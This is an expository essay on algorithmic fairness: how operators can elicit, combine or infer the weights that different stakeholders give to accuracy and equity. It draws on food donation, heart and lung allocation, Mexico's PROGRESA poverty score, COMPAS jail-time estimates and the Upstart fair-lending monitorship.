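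Comparing organisations and writing a rule could give quite different weights for the same person. One staff member gave travel time the most weight when she compared organisations, because she thought of her daily work, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She kept the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. A participant from a recipient organisation trusted his own rule, even though it predicted 76% of his later choices and the model based on his comparisons predicted 90%. Each participant chose between the two models before the vote, and that choice could change their vote.

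In the final system, all 23 models rank every eligible organisation whenever a donation arrives, and the Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the decision. All but one of the participants who discussed voting power thought it should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members shared the 46%, so each had about five times the vote of a person from a recipient organisation.

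Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in donations between organisations (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
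| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The combined models spread the food more evenly and also shortened the drives, so the dispatchers had been well short of the frontier. The charity did not have to make a trade-off on these measures, so the result is little evidence of how well the Borda count settles a painful one. Lee and colleagues compared the combined models only with the dispatchers and with random allocation, so the result also doesn't show that combining was better than using any one participant's model. The simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, and the charity had not yet put the system into use.

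The effects on the participants are better evidence for voting. All of them said involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives and reconsidered when she saw their models. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff put little weight on poverty and access to food.

### Averaged weights for donor hearts

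Zilberstein and colleagues averaged people's weights. They argue that the American transplant network's AHP exercises have people compare the wrong things. Someone who compares blood type with distance is designing the allocation rule, but people know best what they want the rule to achieve. Participants in their study instead compared the results of two imaginary policies on six measures, such as life-years gained per donor heart and survival on the waiting list. The software then searched for a policy that would best achieve what the participants wanted.

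Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the exercise, answering about 40 comparisons each, and another 22 dropped out. More than half of those who finished had doctorates. Zilberstein and colleagues then gave each person ten more comparisons. The weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding those where people said the two policies were too close to separate. Three AI language models that were given people's written explanations as well as their choices did no better than the weighted sums.

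| Measure | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients given a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

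These weights apply to the full range of each measure, for example from 5 to 22 life-years per heart, or from a 20% to an 80% transplant rate for patients from poor communities. On average, then, people valued one more life-year per heart as much as a rise of about 15 percentage points in that transplant rate. But people disagreed. The weights on hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a larger standard deviation, so some people must have cared about these patients far more than average.

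The weights in the table sum to one, but the formula Zilberstein and colleagues give for combining people's weights scales each person's weights so that their squares sum to one. Someone who cares about a single measure then has a total weight of 1, while someone who cares equally about all six has a total of 2.4. For the lender's three people, this scaling moves the combined *w* only from 0.45 to 0.50, and B still wins. In a closer case, the choice of scaling could decide the result, though few participants would notice it. Zilberstein and colleagues say that averaging requires a common scale and that other rules are possible, but they did not test any.

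They then simulated heart allocation from April to December 2019 using real patient records, and scored each policy by the participants' average weights. The best possible policy, with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients, counts as 100%. Current American rules reached 66% and the new policy reached 95%. However, a simple policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most life-years reached 92% without any elicited weights. Consultation made a bigger difference to who got the hearts. The simple policy gave transplants to 60.8% of patients from poor communities and the new policy to 66.2%, though the new policy gained about 0.1 fewer life-years per heart.

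### How averaging can fail a minority

The best-known proposal for averaging weights concerns self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Ritesh Noothigattu and others, used data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a car with failed brakes should hit. The method estimates each person's weights on features of the victims, using about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people, and then averages those weights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examined how this averaging affects a minority.

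They imagine a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group holding the same weights. They draw each group's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each feature. All the arrows are the same length, and the angle between two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If the options are equally likely to differ in any direction, groups at 90° disagree about half of all choices and groups at 180° disagree about all of them. The average is a third arrow between the two. The fraction of disputed choices in which the average sides with the minority is the angle from the majority's arrow to the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

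For a minority that makes up 30% of the population, this works out as follows:

| Angle between the groups | Disputed choices that go the minority's way |
|---|---|
| 30° | 30% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 170° | 4% |

The minority loses the most when it disagrees strongly with the majority, because opposing weights cancel out and leave mainly the majority's view. This can happen even when everyone is honest and acts fairly.

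The problem is milder for the lender. If everyone wants more accuracy and a smaller gap, no weight is negative and the angle can't exceed 90°, so a 30% minority would win at least 26% of disputes. But that share is meaningful only across many separate decisions, like the food charity's, and a lender that picks one model for everybody has only one dispute to settle.

People can also misreport their weights. Suppose two people care only about accuracy and a third cares only about narrowing the gap. If all three are honest, the average gives accuracy twice the weight of narrowing the gap, so *w* is 0.5 and the lender picks B. Now suppose the first two claim to like large gaps and report weights of 0.87 on accuracy and −0.5 on narrowing the gap. Their negative weights cancel the third person's weight of 1, so *w* falls to zero and the lender picks A.

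Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. They also show that the majority wins every dispute in any Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. When the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no equilibrium, in which case at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

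A lender can block this trick by refusing negative weights. The first two people can then at most put all their weight on accuracy, which they were already doing, so B survives. Refusing negative weights protects less when the majority's real view is more balanced, because the majority can then exaggerate a good deal without going below zero.

It is also unclear how often people would try to gain by misreporting their weights. Feffer and colleagues assume that each group can report its weights directly, and they argue informally that its members need not coordinate if they know the average and the sizes of the groups. Participants who answer 40 comparisons usually know neither. Lee and colleagues think it "virtually impossible" for a person to gain by misreporting in their system, because each person's model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. This is a good argument that people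 can't steer a particular donation, but it is weaker for a group with one steady interest, such as volunteers who overstate how much they mind long drives.

Another rule is to take the median of each weight separately. This gives no individual a reason to lie about their preferred weights, but if people form two united groups, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and uses that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of getting its way. Economists have long objected that this method leaves too much to chance.

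A lottery can also give a result that everyone likes less than an available model. If the lender randomly picked one of its original three people for each applicant, it would use model A two-thirds of the time and model C one-third. It could expect 80% accuracy and, if the same group is behind under both models, a gap of 8.7 points. Model B has the same accuracy and a gap of 6 points, so all three people would prefer it to the lottery.

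### Protecting the minority

One remedy is to give each group the same total vote, whatever its size. If the lender's first two people form one group and the third person forms another, averaging their scaled weights gives a *w* of 0.73, and B wins comfortably. In the model used by Feffer and colleagues, two groups with equal votes each win half of their disputes. But individuals then no longer count equally. A person in a group that makes up 10% of applicants has nine times the vote of a person in the other 90%. Somebody also has to decide which groups exist. A smaller correction may be enough, since at an angle of 90° a 30% minority needs about 34% of the vote to win 30% of the disputes.

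Giving each group an equal vote doesn't work well with every rule for combining weights. If two groups choose weights of 0.1 and 3, the median could be any number between them, so both groups would need to accept a tie-breaker.

A minimum guarantee protects a result rather than a share of the vote. The lender could promise that the gap will never exceed 8 points and let the three people vote on the remaining models. B then beats C two to one. The promise holds no matter how small the minority is or what weights others report. But, like any fixed limit, it can imply odd trade-offs. Guarantees to different groups can also conflict. If the lender promised one group a gap of at most 5 points and another group accuracy of at least 78%, none of its three models would meet both.

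With a veto, a group can block an option it finds unacceptable. If each group removes one model, the third person removes A, the other two remove C, and B is left. This works here because B is available as a compromise. If A and C were the only options, the two vetoes would leave nothing. And if the lender already uses A and needs everyone's consent to change, the two people who like A can keep it indefinitely. A veto over change therefore protects whoever is content with the present model, who may not be the group that most needs protection.

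### Negotiating instead of calculating

People can also talk until they agree. They don't need a common scale for their feelings, and they can change their minds or invent an option that no formula would have produced. But what they agree on depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If the lender would keep A, the first two people have no selfish reason to accept B. If it would toss a coin between A and C, all three do better by settling on B, because each prefers B to an even chance of A or C.

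Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, designed a process for such talks and tried it with 18 people without AI training, who took the role of loan applicants judged by a credit-rating model. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. In individual sessions, participants first used an interactive tool that explained eight fairness metrics and showed how the model did on each. The researchers asked them to rank their three favourite metrics, say what level of each kind of fairness would be good enough, and give their reasons. Participants then met in teams to review the definitions, compare their preferences and try to agree on a metric, which could be an existing one or one they defined themselves.

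Luo and colleagues conclude that the process helps people without technical knowledge express and negotiate their preferences. Asking each person alone first is a sensible safeguard because it records what they wanted before they heard from more confident speakers. But the participants discussed which metric to use, and nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it. They also all took part as applicants. Applicants could find it much harder to agree with a lender, who would bear much of the cost of lower accuracy.

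Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, do put accuracy on the table. Their software trains a model to balance accuracy against eight fairness metrics, using whatever weights the stakeholders set. The metrics come from three choices:

- whether to compare groups or matched individuals
- whether to treat differences in qualifications as legitimate or as the result of past disadvantage
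- whether to look at everyone or only at people who truly qualify

All eight metrics are ratios like the one in the four-fifths rule, where 1 means equal treatment. Their shared form should make the weights easier to discuss, although a person still has to set nine of them.

The framework has no fixed rule for combining different people's weights. Rahman and colleagues expect stakeholders to negotiate them, partly to counteract the developers' biases. They show how changing the weights changes the model on four standard data sets, including COMPAS and German Credit. They also present two case studies, on courts and healthcare, which they call "stakeholder-grounded", but their summary and list of contributions don't mention recruiting anyone to set the weights. The work shows that software can act on a negotiated set of weights, but it isn't evidence that real stakeholders have agreed on one.

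## Whose priorities do existing decision rules already carry?

Most operators never ask anyone to set weights, but the decision rule they already use implies them. If a hypothetical lender uses model A (82% accurate, with a 12-point approval gap) when it could have used model B (80% accurate, with a 6-point gap), it is acting as if narrowing the gap by one point were worth less than a third of a point of accuracy. Its managers may believe that, or they may never have heard of model B, but applicants get the same decisions in either case.

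Researchers have inferred the weights behind decisions in a Mexican welfare programme and on the American waiting list for donor lungs. But the fairness metric meant to check an operator's priorities can also have those priorities built into it.

### Fair by definition

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue that common fairness metrics treat the operator's goal as given. They distinguish what the operator cares about, which they call merit, from what matters to the person concerned. For example, an employer cares about how productive an applicant would be, while the applicant cares about having an income.

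Their main example of a fairness metric is predictive parity. An employer satisfies it if the people it hires from each group are equally productive on average. Suppose every applicant is either productive or unproductive, and an employer can predict perfectly which. To maximise profit, it hires all the productive applicants and nobody else. Everyone it hires is then productive, whatever their group, so the employer counts as fair by this metric. This would be true even if it hired 80% of one group and 20% of another, and the second group were less productive only because it had worse schools.

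The error-rate gap has the same limitation because a perfect predictor makes no errors in any group. The argument does not apply to the approval gap, since that gap is calculated without regard to merit.

A fairness metric of this kind can even improve while people become less equal. In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, half of the job applicants belong to an advantaged group and half to a disadvantaged one, and half of each group would be productive. An advantaged person has an outcome of 1 without the job and 2 with it, while a disadvantaged person has 0 without it and 1 with it. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone from the disadvantaged group but only the productive half of the advantaged group, so the average outcome is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 1.5 for the advantaged group. Predictive parity fails because only half of the disadvantaged recruits are productive, compared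 with all of the advantaged ones. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people and predictive parity holds, but the difference in average outcomes doubles from 0.5 to 1.

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts two Black employees will be less available outside regular hours, because one is likely to have children and the other to look after elderly relatives. The company promotes their white colleagues. An economist who defines bias as a departure from profit maximisation would find no bias in this decision.

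Satisfying such metrics often lowers the operator's profit, though, which it shouldn't if they only restated the operator's interests. Kasy replies that the conflict fades as decisions approach the highest possible profit, because the main fairness metrics are then nearly satisfied too. Real lenders don't predict repayment well enough for that to help them much. In the German credit example, closing the error-rate gap would have ruined the lender, so the metric hardly restated the lender's interests. Kasy and Abebe's argument is better read as showing a limit of these metrics. An auditor can use them to find that an employer misjudges one group's productivity, but not to show that hiring purely for productivity is itself the problem.

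### A fairer score and a wider gap in jail time

Kasy and Abebe would rather judge an algorithm by what happens to people. Narayanan (2025) similarly complains in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely related to real outcomes.

Kasy and Abebe tried their approach on the COMPAS records from Broward County, which Kinney also used to illustrate his weighted sum. They estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under three sets of risk scores, where a score above 4 counts as high. The first set was the actual scores. The second, an affirmative-action scenario, lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. The third represented hypothetical perfect prediction, with the maximum score of 10 for everyone who re-offended within two years and a score of 1 for everyone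 else.

| | Affirmative action | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with high scores who re-offended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| White defendants with high scores who re-offended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean jail time, Black defendants | 49.1 days | 53.0 days | 65.9 days |
| Mean jail time, white defendants | 36.9 days | 29.5 days | 42.9 days |
| Black-white gap in mean jail time | 12.2 days | 23.5 days | 23.0 days |
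| Range covering the middle half of all defendants | 23.8 days | 25.0 days | 59.9 days |

Predictive parity improves from left to right, as the difference between the re-offending rates falls from 12 points to 4 and then to zero. The racial gap in mean jail time rises from about 12 days to about 23, entirely because the actual scores replace the affirmative-action ones. Moving from the actual scores to perfect prediction leaves that gap almost unchanged but makes jail time much more unequal among defendants as a whole.

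These figures depend on a causal assumption that Kasy and Abebe call strong. To estimate how a high score affects jail time, they compared defendants who had different scores but were alike in race, sex, age, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The comparison isolates the effect of the score only if nothing missing from the records affects both the score and the time in jail. For example, if homeless defendants tended to get higher scores and judges kept them in jail longer for other reasons, the estimate would wrongly include the extra days in the score's effect.

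The perfect-prediction column is especially hard to interpret. In it, the share of Black defendants with a high score falls from 59% to 52%, yet their mean jail time rises by 13 days. The hiring subsidy example proves that a fairness metric can improve while inequality grows, but how much this would happen in Broward County is much less certain.

### Working back from decisions to weights

Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose an algorithm's objective, and they propose a way to measure whose interests the choice serves. They start with the decisions and find the implied welfare weights, which are the weights on different people's welfare that would make those decisions the best ones. This reverses the usual approach in economics, which starts with the weights and looks for the best decisions.

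Suppose that treating a person costs *c* and brings that person a benefit of *b*. Let ω (omega) be the value of one unit of benefit to that person. Treatment is worth its cost if ω × *b* is greater than *c*. As long as the benefit is positive, dividing both sides by *b* gives:

- if the rule treats the person, ω > *c*/*b*
- if the rule refuses the person, ω < *c*/*b*
- if the rule leaves it to chance, ω = *c*/*b*

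A hypothetical welfare office has training places that cost 10 each. A place would benefit Y by 5 and X by 20, and the office trains Y but not X. Training Y makes sense only if ω, the weight on a person's benefit, is above 10/5, or 2, for Y, and refusing X makes sense only if ω is below 10/20, or 0.5, for X. Together, the decisions imply that a unit of benefit to Y counts for more than four times as much as a unit to X. The cost doesn't affect this ratio as long as it is the same for both. If each place cost 30, the limits would be 6 and 1.5.

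Suppose the office trains X and refuses Y. The weight on X must be above 0.5 and the weight on Y below 2, so both could be 1, or the weight on Y could be three times the weight on X. A critic who looked only at who got the training would see favouritism towards X, although the office might just be giving it to those who benefit most.

Two decisions give only limits, but more decisions can narrow them. If the office trains everyone like Y who would gain more than 4 and everyone like X who would gain more than 16, the weights are 10/4 and 10/16, and their ratio is exactly four.

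Kasy and Abebe suggest interpreting these weights as a measure of different people's social power. That interpretation requires evidence about what the operator knew. If the office mistakenly thought that X would gain only 4 from the training, refusing X would imply only that ω for X was below 2.5, and the office could have given both people the same weight. The calculated weights would then reflect a factual mistake rather than a preference for Y. They would still describe the effect on X correctly, since X goes without the training either way.

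### The weights behind a Mexican poverty score

The most detailed attempt to recover weights from a real programme concerns PROGRESA, which the Mexican government launched in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time) if they kept up doctor's visits and school attendance, which almost all did. A poverty score determined which households in poor villages qualified. Officials classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then built a formula that approximated this classification from characteristics such as housing, occupation and language. Villagers could review the resulting list at a meeting, but few households changed category. No one had to decide, at any stage of this procedure, how much an indigenous family's welfare should count.

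Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, recovered the weights in two steps. They first compared 320 randomly chosen villages, where the government introduced the programme in 1998, with another 186 that did not get it until 2000, to estimate how much different kinds of household gained. The payments raised household consumption by about 16% on average, slightly reduced young children's sick days, and had little effect on missed school days. Consumption rose more in Indigenous households than in others.

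The second step was to find the weights that would make the score's actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely. In the model, the value of helping a household is

weight on the household × (value of the effects on consumption, health and schooling + a fixed value of receiving the money)

The weight on a household depends on its income, its size, the age of its head, whether the head is indigenous, and whether the head finished middle school.

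Rankings alone can't separate the weight a policy gives to households from the weight it gives to effects, because household weights could produce any ranking by themselves. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 and other details of the household's mix of ages and sexes, change how much a household benefits but not the weight the policy gives it. If officials did favour some of these households regardless of how much they benefit, the results would be misleading.

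| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' median weight, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.61 | −0.17 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each additional member | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

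The table's numbers are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means that a characteristic made no difference and small values are roughly percentage differences. The ranking strongly favoured indigenous households, but the implied weight on their welfare was about 17% lower than on otherwise similar households. As with the welfare office that trained X, this is because indigenous households gained much more from the money. A policy with equal weights on everybody would have given them a priority of 1.99 on the table's scale, but they got 0.61.

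The negative weight on indigenous households is less certain than the general pattern. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the implied weight was slightly positive. It was also positive when they used only whether each household qualified, not its place in the ranking. The published abstract claims only that the programme didn't give these households a higher weight. That is enough to rebut a charge of ethnic favouritism in the ranking, but it doesn't show that officials valued indigenous families less. Officials also designed the score before the trial had shown who gained most.

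The weights can also show where a policy overrides people's own priorities. Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking put more weight on consumption than the households themselves did. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a shorter account of the research, they suggest this could happen if officials feared parents weren't spending enough on their children.

### Do officials and the public want different things?

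Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about which households should get priority and which effects mattered most. They describe the median answers as similar to the weights implied by the 1999 score. Both sets of weights favour poorer, larger and less educated households, though the survey estimates for income and household size are too imprecise to rule out no preference. Both also give consumption more weight than households do. This suggests that officials' weights do not always differ from the public's.

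The clearest disagreement was over indigenous households, which residents favoured. Björkegren and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the programme had used the residents' weights to help the same number of households. Average consumption would have been about 1% higher, with slightly fewer sick days and missed school days. But being indigenous would have given a household a boost of 2.29 in the ranking instead of 0.61. Two policies can therefore have almost the same average results but send the money to different families.

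When the government expanded the programme in 2003, it changed the score to give older and smaller households more priority. The new score still favoured poorer households, but less strongly. A household with twice another's income had about 12% less weight under the 1999 score and about 5% less under the 2003 score. The implied weight on indigenous households changed from negative to slightly positive. All five weights in the table moved closer to the weights residents stated twenty years later.

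That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the officials were following public opinion. People may have thought differently in 1999, and the median doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. The respondents were Mexican residents in general, not just the villagers the programme ranked, and the welfare experiments in America and Britain found that people who claim benefits can differ from those who don't.

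### Distance and donor lungs

The American transplant network carried out a similar exercise on its own rules. It used to offer donor lungs by zone. A patient within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital came before anyone farther away, even if the more distant patient was sicker. Blood type and age further divided the zones into 36 classes. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, fitted a points formula to 6,466 rankings of patients, made in 2018 for lungs from adult donors. In the formula, being 143 nautical miles closer counted the same as 25 extra points on a 100-point scale of medical priority.

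A policy strategist at the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the network, recalls in UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* that many people were "shocked" by the weight on distance. They had known distance mattered, but nobody had put a number on it before.

Stewart and colleagues rank distance as by far the most important factor, but they compare the full range of each factor, and distances in their data run to 4,415 nautical miles. Over the first 500 miles, distance changes a patient's score by 3.5 points, slightly less than the 3.8 points between the lowest and highest medical priority. The formula also averages a rule that did not trade distance against medical priority in this way, since distance alone decided between patients in different zones and had no effect within a zone. Stewart and colleagues warn that the recovered weights may not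 be what policymakers intended, and they think the weights are mainly useful for comparison with an ideal policy.

The network treated the old weights as a starting point for discussion, then asked patients, families and professionals for new ones through the AHP exercise. In the scoring system that followed in 2023, placement efficiency, which covers distance and travel costs, made up 10% of the available points. In November 2025 the network's board voted to raise this to 15% and shrink every other part in proportion. The *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, attributes the change to a rise in the number of organs going to patients out of order. Patients and doctors wrote in to demand the five points back, an objection they could not have made under the old zones, which had no such number.

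### How old priorities stay in place

Implied weights become entrenched most easily when nobody knows that anyone chose them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an algorithm that assesses risk in child-welfare cases. The research found that the developers' design decisions worked as policy choices but were not subject to democratic oversight. A software default can have the same effect. Someone who leaves a cut-off at 50% treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, even if they only meant to keep the default.

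A default also becomes the baseline for judging alternatives. If the invented lender already uses A, whoever proposes B has to justify losing 2 points of accuracy. A's supporters would have to justify widening the gap by 6 points if the lender were using B instead.

An operator can entrench its priorities more deeply by estimating weights from its past decisions and building them into the next rule. Suppose an analyst studies a welfare office that trained people like Y and refused people like X, and concludes that benefits to Y should count four times as much as benefits to X. The office then has one place on a new course, which would bring a benefit of 4 to Y or 15 to X. With the weights applied, the benefit to Y counts as 16, so Y gets the place. The office has extended its old preference to a decision it had never made before. And if it originally refused people like X because it underestimated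 how much they would benefit, the analyst has treated a factual mistake as a value judgment, and better estimates of the benefits won't remove that mistake from the weights.

The next analyst may then find even more consistent evidence for the same ratio, since the office has been using it to make decisions.

*Superhuman Fairness* (2023) proposes learning the balance between performance and fairness from past human decisions, with the aim of improving on those decisions instead of copying them. A new model can still inherit the weights in past decisions, even if it is required to do better on every measure. If the lender's past decisions were 81% accurate with a gap of 13 points, A is the only one of its three models that improves on both. If they were 79% accurate with a gap of 9 points, only B does. In either case, the lender could truthfully say that its new model was better on both measures,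 though it would have stayed close to its old priorities.

Sometimes the old priorities should be kept. If an elected council settled a policy after open debate, and a software team's job is only to apply it more consistently, the team has no authority to choose new weights. It can respect the council's choice by fitting the software to past decisions. An operator may also need temporary weights while it consults people, and the current rule's weights are at least familiar. In either case, the operator should be able to show that the original decision-makers understood the likely effects and that people who lost out had a real chance to object. It should also publish the weights so others can judge whether they still want them.

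Outsiders can calculate the weights a decision rule implies without waiting for its operator to do so. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a local organisation could do this for a proposed vaccine plan and present the results at a public hearing. The organisation would need good evidence about who benefits, ideally from a randomised trial. It would also have to choose which outcomes and characteristics to include, and those choices reflect priorities too.

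The 1999 poverty score would have been a poor model for the 2003 formula. Fitting the new formula to the 1999 rankings would have preserved the apparently lower weight on indigenous households, which the actual revision removed.

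## What happens when operator and affected people disagree?

Upstart is an American company whose software helps banks decide on consumer loans. The city of Amsterdam wanted software to screen welfare applications. Both let outsiders examine their models and made many of the changes the outsiders asked for, but each refused one demand. Upstart rejected its monitor's view of how much accuracy a lender should be willing to give up for fairness. Amsterdam's welfare advisers wanted the city to drop its model, but the city carried on with it.

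### A lender agrees to a monitor

Upstart's model uses information about borrowers' education as well as ordinary credit data to predict whether they will default or repay early. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders using such data might charge more to people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but it stopped grouping colleges by average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where one minority made up most of the students would not rank lower on average.

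In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights law organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). Relman Colfax tested the model with the help of outside statisticians and published four reports. It could recommend changes, but Upstart decided whether to make them. The two advocacy groups spoke for borrowers, who were not parties to the agreement.

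Under the agreement, the monitor was to look for less discriminatory versions of the model that kept its predictive power. The agreement did not specify how much predictive power a version could lose and still qualify.

### The three-step test

The monitor took its method from the American law on disparate impact, which can make a practice illegal because it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of the four reports, sets out the test as three questions:

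1. Does the model cause disproportionate harm to a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need?

For the first step, the monitor mainly used the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If the invented lender's model A approves 60% of one group and 48% of the other, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor considered a ratio below 0.90 worth investigating if it was unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio for Black applicants to Upstart was below 0.90. Women and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups in early 2022, but their ratios were above 0.90.

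The monitor did not adjust these ratios for creditworthiness, because a factor that predicts repayment may still have a less harmful substitute. It stressed that a low ratio does not prove a lender broke the law. In its experience with other credit models, a serious disparity for at least one group was not unusual.

For the second step, the monitor simply assumed that Upstart could show a legitimate need to predict defaults and early repayments.

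The third step was a search for better models. Software tried many combinations of the existing variables and changed the settings that control how the model learns, producing many candidates with different accuracy and approval ratios. The monitor ruled out any candidate that created a serious new disparity for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. It also would not recommend a model that was "meaningfully worse" than the current one, and most of the later argument was about what that phrase meant.

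### What the search found

Upstart measures accuracy with an error score, where a lower number is better. The exact formula is confidential. The monitor calculated the current model's average score on five samples of past loans and estimated that the average had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise with similar loans, the new average would have about a 68% chance of being within 10 points of the old one and about a 95% chance of being within 20. The monitor decided to accept alternatives that scored up to 10 points worse.

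Two of the candidates show what was at stake:

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still, and at least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan offer | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
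| Within the monitor's 10-point limit | Yes | No |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the model under test before the monitor finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart run the same search on later versions and adopt any alternative that passed.

Both alternatives were expected to raise Upstart's direct income, because it earns a fee for each loan, but to reduce profits for the banks and investors who fund the loans. Upstart might then have lost their business.

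The profit estimates are uncertain because the calculation treats the current model's predictions as true. If that model wrongly rates someone a bad risk, the calculation counts them as a likely loss when another model approves them. The monitor found signs that all three models predicted too many defaults, and that Model 4 did so the least. The records also can't show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

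Two further tests suggested that Model 2's worse score might not matter much in practice. When judged only on predicting defaults, Model 2 did as well as the current model. The monitor also built a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative from loans made before December 2018. The fairer one scored 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five subsets of those later loans. This second test is less convincing than it looks because the monitor had used records up to 2021 to choose which variables to drop, so the fairer model had indirectly benefited from information about the loans used to test it.

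The public report leaves out the approval ratios to protect Upstart's confidential information. Readers can see how much accuracy Model 2 lost but not how much it narrowed the racial gap, so nobody outside the process can work out what weight on fairness adopting or rejecting the model would have implied.

### How one model can pass and fail

An invented example with ordinary accuracy scores, where higher is better, shows why Upstart and the monitor disagreed. A lender tries its current model and a fairer alternative on the same five samples of past loans:

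| Sample | Current model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.772 | 0.766 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.814 | 0.806 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.004 |
| **Average** | **0.800** | **0.794** | **0.006** |
| Standard error | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The monitor would start from the current model's average score of 0.800, plus or minus 0.010. The lender chose a model that could easily score anywhere from 0.790 to 0.810, so the monitor presumes that any score in this range meets the lender's needs. The alternative averages 0.794, so it passes.

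Upstart would start from the difference in accuracy between the two models, which is 0.006, plus or minus 0.002. That range excludes zero, so the alternative is almost certainly less accurate on loans like these, and it fails.

Upstart's method is better for testing whether the alternative is less accurate. Some samples are harder to predict, and a hard sample lowers both models' scores. Comparing the models on the same sample removes most of that variation, so the standard error of the difference is a fifth of the standard error of the current model's score.

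The monitor, by contrast, was asking whether the loss is large enough to matter. Its answer assumes that a lender who tolerates uncertainty of 0.010 should also tolerate an average loss of 0.006, but the second doesn't follow from the first. A commuter may put up with a train that is sometimes ten minutes early and sometimes ten minutes late, and still object to a new timetable that adds six minutes to every journey.

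The monitor's limit also depends on how much testing the lender does. The monitor calculated that with 15 samples instead of five, Upstart's limit would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would still have narrowly passed. More testing would shrink the limit further without changing how much investors could afford to lose or how much applicants could gain.

But Upstart's approach has an equally serious problem, since with enough data even a trivial loss of accuracy becomes statistically significant. Upstart built its current model to be as accurate as possible, so a fairer model will usually be at least slightly less accurate. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), warns that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will adopt fairer models "rarely if ever". Lenders could then run elaborate fairness tests that make them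 look fair but rarely change which model they use.

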